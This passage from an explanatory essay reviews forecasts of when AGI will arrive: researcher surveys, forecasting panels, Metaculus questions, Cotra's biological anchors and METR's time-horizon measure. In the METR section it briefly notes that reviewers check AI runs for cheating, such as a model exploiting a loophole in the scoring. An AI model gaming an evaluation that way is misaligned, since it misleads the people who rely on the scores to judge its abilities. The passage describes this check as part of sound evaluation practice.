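Pooling the same answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) moves the 50% year from 2047 for HLMI alone to 2073. Adamczewski doesn't claim that 2073 is right. He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and his confidence in pooling as moderate. But he found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, and quoting only HLMI is also a choice about which answers to count. AI Impacts acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that leaving out the FAOL answers was biased.

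His most useful suggestion is to show how much the respondents disagree, which a single fitted curve doesn't show. For automation by 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%.

### How the date has moved

| Round | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Years away | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
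| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The date barely moved for six years, then came forward by more than a decade in 14 months. Some accounts give the jump as 12 years and others as 13 because AI Impacts later recalculated the 2022 figure as 2060. The obvious explanation for the jump is that researchers who answered in October 2023 had just seen the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also started inviting people from four more venues, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

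The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. AI Impacts also asks about tasks such as folding laundry, and 32 of these appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The year by which researchers gave a task a 50% chance of being achieved moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. One explanation is that ChatGPT made a general machine seem more plausible without giving researchers much new information about specific tasks. A less flattering explanation is that answers to the HLMI question reflect the mood of the field.

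Older forecasts give another reason for suspicion. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern in which forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern so far, because the estimated wait has shrunk in every round, but the latest estimate of 18 years falls within that range. If the estimate is still 18 years in 2030, there will be a good case that the pattern applies to these surveys too.

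Before the series began, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

The latest figure of 2042 is for AI Impacts' harder target, whereas Müller and Bostrom's definition covered only most professions, at the level of a typical person. Researchers now give the harder target about the same date that experts gave the easier one 12 years earlier, which is a large change, even allowing for the different groups surveyed.

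The 2042 figure is also old. AI Impacts published the answers about 21 months after respondents gave them, and the respondents were judging the systems of 2024. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the HLMI date moved five years earlier. At the same pace, a survey in October 2026 would give about 2034. This is only an extrapolation, and opinion could just as well have stalled, as it did after 2016. The 2042 figure therefore can't be assumed to reflect what researchers think today. The delay doesn't affect comparisons between rounds, which are the best use of the survey.

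### The 56-year gap

Every round of the survey has produced an awkward gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The gap shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still considers the cause unclear.

One of Grace and colleagues' earlier guesses was that people picture physical work when they think of occupations and office work when they think of tasks. The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated are some evidence against this, since no manual trade made the top five categories in 2023. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical work, so many respondents apparently thought that jobs like their own would be among the last. Science came next with 77, followed by healthcare, management and the arts.

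Another possible explanation for the gap, which the blogger thezvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey*, is that respondents expected humans to bar AI from completely taking over at least one job. Answering on that basis would go against the instructions, but "full automation of labour" does sound like a prediction about the labour market.

The HLMI group's assumption that science would continue undisrupted could also explain some of the 56-year gap. It could explain the whole gap only if the FAOL group expected something close to a collapse of research.

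In his reanalysis, Adamczewski plotted the chances respondents gave to full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. One would expect this pattern if two groups had read the question differently or disagreed about whether machines can do every kind of work, but uncertainty about a date doesn't normally produce it. An average across the two clusters lands in a period that relatively few respondents would have picked.

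AI Impacts could test several of these ideas with little effort. It could ask some of the full automation of labor (FAOL) group to assume that science continues undisrupted, and let others skip the questions about particular jobs. It could also ask respondents what they had in mind when they answered.

### Doubts about current methods

Researchers can expect AGI and still think that companies are pursuing it the wrong way. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches, by building larger models with more data and computing power, was unlikely to produce AGI. A report by the news agency AFP, published in Fortune (2025), presented this result alongside academics' suspicions about the industry's claims. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of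 Darmstadt, said in the report that businesses have made big investments which "have to pay off".

The survey of 475 people accompanied a review of the field by a panel of 24 researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder, 67% of the participants were academics and 53% were in North America. So, like the AI Impacts survey, it included too few company researchers. Academics have their own interests too, since someone whose research offers an alternative to large models has a reason to hope that large models will fail.

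The question's wording also limits what the result shows. "Current approaches" is vague, because a company may add a new training method to a language model and call it scaling, while a critic calls the same method the missing breakthrough. The website Digital Journal ran the same AFP report, by Tom Barfield, with a photo caption that narrowed the claim to large language models, which changes its meaning again. The question also gives no date, so a respondent could think that scaling will fail but still expect the necessary new idea in 2028 and AGI in 2030.

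Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. That question had no timeline either, so respondents could agree whether they expected AGI within a year or in a thousand years.

The publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI between 1 and 9 October 2026. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

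These answers are far more optimistic than anything in the AI Impacts survey, but the definition is much easier to meet. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The system doesn't have to do every task, or do any of them more cheaply than a person. A researcher could consistently say that AGI already exists under this definition and forecast HLMI for 2060.

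The poll is also very small. The 22.3% who think AGI exists are 23 of the 103 respondents. Nothing suggests that the respondents were a random sample of researchers, and even if they were, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Contributing to a preprint was enough to qualify, whereas AI Impacts requires a publication at one of six selective venues. The poll can show that a noticeable minority of people who write AI papers think AGI is here, but not how large that minority is in the field or how much opinion has moved since December 2024.

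The Cybernews survey does help interpret the AAAI result, though. It also asked whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 54 people (52.4%) said it does. Yet 68 people said that AGI exists or will exist within five years. If all 103 respondents answered both questions, at least 19 hold both views (54 + 68 − 103 = 19). Perhaps some of the 19 were careless, but the rest presumably expect the breakthrough soon. So the 76% in the AAAI survey can't be read as a forecast that AGI is far off.

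### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Knowing how to build a system is a different skill from predicting what people will be able to build in 20 years, as Grace and colleagues concede. As far as they know, their respondents have no unusual talent for forecasting, and they cite research in which experts forecast poorly in their own subjects.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that AI could solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics in 27 years, but an even chance of HLMI, which covers every task, in 24. Different people answered the two questions, and machines could arguably outdo human workers at every task without solving problems that no human has solved, but few respondents probably had this distinction in mind.

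AI researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot". Their forecasts vary too widely for all of the 44% to be right.

The usual defence of such surveys is that a group's average forecast can be accurate even when individual forecasts aren't, because guesses that are too early cancel out guesses that are too late. Grace and colleagues are rightly cautious about this argument. AI researchers read the same papers and try the same new models, so their errors are likely to lean the same way. The jump in 2023 may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but if so, most researchers' forecasts in 2022 had been too late, and averaging them hadn't corrected the error.

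Grace has another, more persuasive defence. She recommends treating the dates as rough estimates that call for closer study. She argues that decisions about AI depend on guesses about its future, even if nobody writes them down, and that many fairly well-informed people will often guess better than whoever is in charge. For example, a government that plans a 30-year training programme for accountants has already made an implicit forecast about AGI, probably without consulting anyone.

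## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and public polls

AI Impacts sends each round of its survey to a new group of researchers, few of whom have any record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to improve on this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people every month and includes superforecasters, who have such a record. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median expert expected that agreement to come in 2050.

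In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a forecast, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in November 2030. Different definitions account for much of that 20-year gap. But in 2022, superforecasters and Metaculus users also disagreed by at least 20 years when answering very similar questions, so the choice of forecasters matters a lot too.

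### The same people every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also has 60 superforecasters. The public sample has about 1,400 people, most of whom were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for differences in things like age but not for a greater interest in answering surveys about the future.

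Each monthly round, or wave, has its own topics, such as robotics, security or AI research, and panelists explain their forecasts in writing. Some waves also produce questions for later ones. For example, panelists listed the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, and the most common answers became a forecasting question in the next wave, according to a team member in the discussion under the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

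Because the panel keeps the same people, the institute could see how their views had changed when it repeated a question from its first wave in April and May 2026. Panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

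A change in respondents could explain why the AI Impacts date jumped in 2023, but it can't explain the changes in this panel's forecasts, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered each time. Over nine months, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, which an average would hide. Sarma and colleagues hope that tracking the same people will help to separate genuine changes of mind from noise and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. Since so many people moved in opposite directions over the same period, the changes probably include a lot of noise.

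### The panel's definition of AGI

For the AGI question, which panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- It can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
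- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The imagined desk machine, at three times the cost of an employee, would meet the panel's price criterion, and its lack of a body wouldn't matter, but it might not be able to do enough different jobs. A system that outperformed nine in ten accountants, lawyers and programmers but not nine in ten actuaries would not count as AGI for this panel. Fixing the standard at 2025 performance is sensible, because otherwise it would rise as AI helped workers get better at their jobs.

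Descriptions of this definition vary, partly because the institute words it differently in a footnote to its own summary. The footnote dates AGI to the year when a product on the market first beats the best people at "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks. Beating the best people is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote is looser in other ways, since "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations and there is no price limit. The two-part definition is the one to use because the institute presents it as the wording behind the forecasts.

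Panelists also forecast when LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would first exist. They gave the probability that more than half would agree before 2100, and then the year in which they expected this to happen. That could easily be later than the year in which a company first builds the system, because it takes time to establish that a machine outperforms the best tenth of people in every desk job in the economy, and experts would argue about it.

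### From 2050 to an unconditional date

The 2050 figure holds only if the panel agrees this century that AGI exists. To get an ordinary probability, multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the median expert's answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050. The institute also published the years by which experts gave a 25% and a 75% chance, and the same calculation works for those.

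| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, but their conditional 50% date was 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

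These figures are rough because the institute took the median of each answer separately. In a panel of three, for example, the first member might put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 20%. The second might answer 80% and 80%, and the third 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' individual forecasts for AGI by 2050 are 19%, 64% and 15%, with a median of 19%.

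The real panel is probably less awkward, since people who think AGI is likely presumably also tend to expect it soon. If everyone had the same rank on both answers, one person would be the median on both, and multiplying the two medians would give exactly that person's forecast.

Even the panel's uncorrected date of 2050 is later than the AI Impacts surveys' dates for high-level machine intelligence, which were 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. This is so although the AI Impacts standard also covers physical work and is stricter on price. The panel's standard is harder in other ways, because it requires the system to be on sale, beat the best tenth of professionals and convince a majority of the panel. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, whereas AI Impacts surveys only AI researchers.

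The experts' other answers suggest that they consider breadth the difficult part. They put eight-hour software tasks at 2030, two decades before their conditional date for AGI. On average, they also gave AI a 35% chance of reaching at least Level 9 on Silver's scale by 2040, although their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but apparently a good number of experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

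### Three futures to choose from

An earlier LEAP question, in the survey's first wave, asked panelists to forecast which of the institute's scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 would fit best: slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, objected that even the slow scenario was extremely demanding.

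In that scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It performs as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined home tasks of an hour or less. It can make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's release. In some homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. None of the three scenarios describes progress more or less stopping.

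The critic worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards numbers or examples they have just seen. If the lowest of three options is already high, the middle one looks like the moderate guess. The critic also noted that Metaculus users, who tend to be optimistic about AI, didn't expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

A survey author replied, in a personal capacity, that panelists were choosing the best match, so those who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario described could still pick it. The author trusted a sophisticated panel to understand this, and mentioned that some panelists instead thought the slow scenario had already happened. Another forum user found that view crazy.

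The reply addresses the complaint that skeptics had no option to choose, but not the worry about anchoring, which affects even people who understand the question. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to show some panelists a different set of scenarios. The author said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the great majority of its questions are ordinary, checkable forecasts.

The critics won their other complaint, which was about what the numbers meant. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

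But a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will progress so fast that everyone votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both could write 23%, though only the second sees a 23% chance of progress that fast. The critic compared the mistake to reading a predicted vote share of 55% for a presidential candidate as a 55% chance of winning.

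In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The critic credited another forum user, titotal, with persuading the institute to make the change.

The institute had a decent reason for asking the odd question. It wants to reward accurate forecasts, and it can count votes in 2030, but nobody can directly measure "the general level of AI progress." The 2026 AGI question also depends on a future vote, but it avoids the mistake because the 80% is the panelists' probability that a majority would agree.

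### The tournament of 2022

The institute had asked superforecasters about AGI before. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the AI results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting long-term dangers. They worked in teams, argued with each other and competed for prizes for good written reasoning. Some questions looked as far ahead as 2100, too late to pay forecasters based on the outcome, so for distant questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

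For AGI, they also needed someone to decide whether it had arrived, so they chose the philosopher Nick Bostrom and asked when he would affirm that AGI exists.

| Median forecast, October 2022 | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

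The tournament was large, but few of its participants answered this question. "All experts" includes specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks, and only five AI experts. Over the four months, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42%, while the AI experts' spread roughly tripled. In a group of five, one person changing their mind could have caused that increase, so it is weak evidence about how experts argue.

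The teams' reasons for expecting AGI sooner included impressive recent progress and the possibility that larger models would keep improving at a predictable rate. Those who expected it later thought this pattern might not continue and that new breakthroughs would be necessary. One argument for a later date was that we may live in a simulation in which AGI is impossible. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, 30 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

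Over the following months the organisers surveyed the participants again, this time without incentives or teamwork. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070, compared with the 20.5% that superforecasters had given Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. The two questions used different definitions, and 78 superforecasters answered the later one, while about 30 had answered the earlier one.

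But the follow-up survey also contains a contradiction that neither difference can explain. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't explain gaps that large. People seem to agree with a confident statement more readily than they write down a probability of 50%, so the share of poll respondents who "agree" that AGI is coming may overstate how many would give it even odds.

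Comparing the tournament's results with LEAP's suggests that superforecasters' estimates have moved much further than experts'. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, and in 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave it about a 40% chance by 2047. Experts put the chance by 2050 at 45.5% in 2022 and about 40% in 2026. The questions and the people were different, so the small drop among experts means very little.

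The change among superforecasters is harder to dismiss, and it may have continued recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that when the two groups disagreed in late 2025, the experts tended to predict more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters predicted earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks.

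### Metaculus's two versions of AGI

Metaculus users earn points for accuracy and can change their forecasts whenever they like. The site publishes the median forecast and the range that covers the middle half. People quote the forecasts from two long-running questions as the site's AGI date, but the questions describe quite different machines.

A user named Anthony wrote the easier one, and its history shows how the word AGI has shifted. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version that called the target simply AGI. The same question now has a more modest title, as in Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Under the early version's rules, one system has to do all of the following:

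- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language comprehension problems;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
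- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system has to be unified enough to explain its own exam answers or describe what it sees in the game, so four separate programs packaged together would not qualify. Its developers can settle the question with a public demonstration or just a confident, credible statement. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

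A typical college-educated person could do everything on the list. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), an edition of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, described the target as easier than full human-level intelligence but still impressive because the tasks are so different. At the time, forecasters expected AI to reach it in 2036. Today's models do far harder mathematics than the SAT, so the date may now depend partly on whether any company chooses to train its best model to play a video game from 1984.

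The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), in which a single system must again meet every requirement. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, a site where users bet play money, the system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send each other text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic ability and high scores on the benchmarks MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and APPS (programming problems).

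Metaculus forecasters have changed their minds about this question more than once.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2022 dates come from Hadshar, the August 2025 date from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the February 2026 date from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

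During 2025 the median forecast for general AI moved more than three years later, but by October 2026 it had moved most of the way back, for a net change of seven months since February 2025. Forecasters also became somewhat more certain. In February 2025 the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and by October 2026 it ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The middle half of Metaculus's latest forecast for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026, a month before the reading was taken. A past date can still be correct because, under the early rules, the official date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges decide much later that it qualified. Some forecasters may think that a system already announced will qualify, while others have probably forgotten to update their forecasts.

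The site's forecasts also don't fit together perfectly. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that the first superintelligent AI would appear 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, so superintelligence would arrive ten months before the first general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, especially when a quarter of the forecast lies beyond 117 months, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the same crowd's other answers don't support each of these dates very well.

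### Why the platform and the panel disagree by decades

Part of the answer is that Metaculus set a list of tests, whereas the panel defined AGI by how well it does jobs. A company can train a system for the tests, and the question closes once a system passes them. To meet the panel's definition, a system has to beat the best professionals at nine-tenths of the tasks in every desk occupation. Those tasks include some that no benchmark covers, such as chasing a supplier or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. As Longterm Wiki notes, a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests for general AI and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers.

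Some forecasters say much the same. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small market on whether its creator will think the system that eventually settles the harder question falls short of real AGI. Traders gave that a 76% chance. The market involves so little play money that it is only anecdotal evidence, but it addresses the issue unusually directly.

Metaculus's definition of general AI is stricter than the panel's definition of AGI in one respect, because it requires robotic skills. If robotics turns out to be the last obstacle, the panel's AGI could arrive first, reversing the current order of the two forecast dates.

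The two dates also rest on different conditions, and adjusting for them widens the gap. LEAP's 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance its experts gave that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Metaculus's date covers nearly all outcomes, since in February 2025 forecasters put only 1.7% of their probability on general AI arriving after 2199. The fair comparison is therefore between 2030 for Metaculus and roughly 2057 for LEAP.

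The other major difference is in who makes the forecasts, and the 2022 tournament offers a rare chance to see how much that matters. Besides the Bostrom question, it included one about "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, show broad expert knowledge, write programs and play *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Hadshar, these criteria were stricter than those for Metaculus's weakly general AI and looser than those for its general AI. Metaculus users forecast weakly general AI for 2028 and general AI for 2040, so they would presumably have put advanced AI between those dates. The tournament's experts forecast it for 2046 and its superforecasters for 2060.

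For superforecasters, then, at least 20 years of the difference in 2022 was not due to the target. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to forecast it. The tournament's superforecasters had proved themselves mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, where predicting little change often works. That habit could have made their AGI forecasts less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most.

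Superforecasters' views have changed so much since 2022 that it is unclear how much of the gap still comes from who is forecasting. The institute could easily find out by asking its panel Metaculus's exact question.

### What the public expects

The panel's public sample expects slower progress than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters, so its question about eight-hour software tasks offers the best comparison. The public's forecast for these tasks is 2037, seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

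The public expected AI to improve quickly in the near term, so doubts about near-term progress don't explain this. In the same wave, respondents forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by the research organisation METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, so all three groups expected the record to at least double within about eight months.

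After that, the public apparently expected progress to slow sharply. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half doublings, but the public's answers allow a decade for it. The experts' answers imply a milder slowdown, with about three or four years for the last one and a quarter doublings. Many people may have expected AI to run into obstacles after 2026, but the medians alone aren't enough to establish that. A simpler possibility is that people thought about the two questions separately and didn't notice what their answers implied together.

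A poll with ready-made options gave a different result. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, summarises a 2026 study by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues, which gave people three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The respondents included 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy. The public and the AI specialists thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did.

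The question format may explain why the public seems to expect AGI late in one survey and early in the other. Someone with no firm opinion who sees three scenarios may assign a fair amount of probability to each, including the dramatic one. When asked for a year, with no options to choose from, the same person may pick one comfortably far away. If so, neither result is strong evidence of a settled public view on when AGI will arrive.

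The public in LEAP has also changed its mind the least. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 on Silver's scale, while the superforecasters' average rose more than five times as much.

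## Projections from measured trends and computing power

Forecasters can also calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one, usually starting from the price of computing and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Some of the resulting dates are now far earlier than those in most surveys. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for this kind of modelling, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows its development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Six months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had put a fairly similar milestone around the middle of the century.

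Most of the arithmetic behind such dates is simple. It is much harder to decide what level of the measured quantity would amount to AGI, and whether the trend will last long enough to reach it.

### The biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), and when someone would be able to afford it. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, shaped the debate about timelines for several years.

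Cotra started with her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, and nobody knew how much more, so she used six guesses, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

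| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
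| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation that all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ operations comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 10⁹ seconds, or thirty-odd years. The evolution figure is about 10⁴¹ operations. For the three neural network anchors, the computation required depends greatly on how long feedback takes. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that runs a company may wait a year, so each lesson requires much more computation.

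Cotra then estimated when each amount would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. The largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to about 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms as well, the affordable amount of effective computation doubles

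1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 times a year.

At that rate, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by about 2.6 years. Once the budget reaches its ceiling, the delay rises to about 4.2 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so their dates are at least 43 years apart.

The weighted result was a median of roughly 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022 Cotra moved her personal median to 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold for what AI would need to do. She now thought an AI that could take over AI research would be enough, because it could help develop the rest. She also thought it more plausible that training on tasks with quick feedback would be enough, which would require less computing power.

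In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains and expected supercomputers to match them by about 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach of basing AI forecasts on biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needed. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method was better for putting bounds on the date than for giving a precise one.

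That is a fair defence, but the bounds are very wide, and the median depends mostly on weights that Cotra chose by judgement. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or 20 times the raw lifetime figure. GPT-4 wasn't AGI on any ordinary reading, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time, though the higher anchors remain untested.

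Later forecasters kept the general approach and updated the inputs. Sarma and colleagues write that by early 2026, models that start from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. They also want outsiders to challenge these models' assumptions as thoroughly as people challenge those of climate models, but this has hardly happened yet.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters can extend a trend in what AI can do without estimating how much computation a brain uses, but they need a measure that lasts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks don't last because models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then write harder tests whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

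METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of tasks by how long people take to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each AI model then tries every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a loophole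 in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

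### How fast the horizon doubles

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that the trend might have sped up, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time in 2024 may have been four months.

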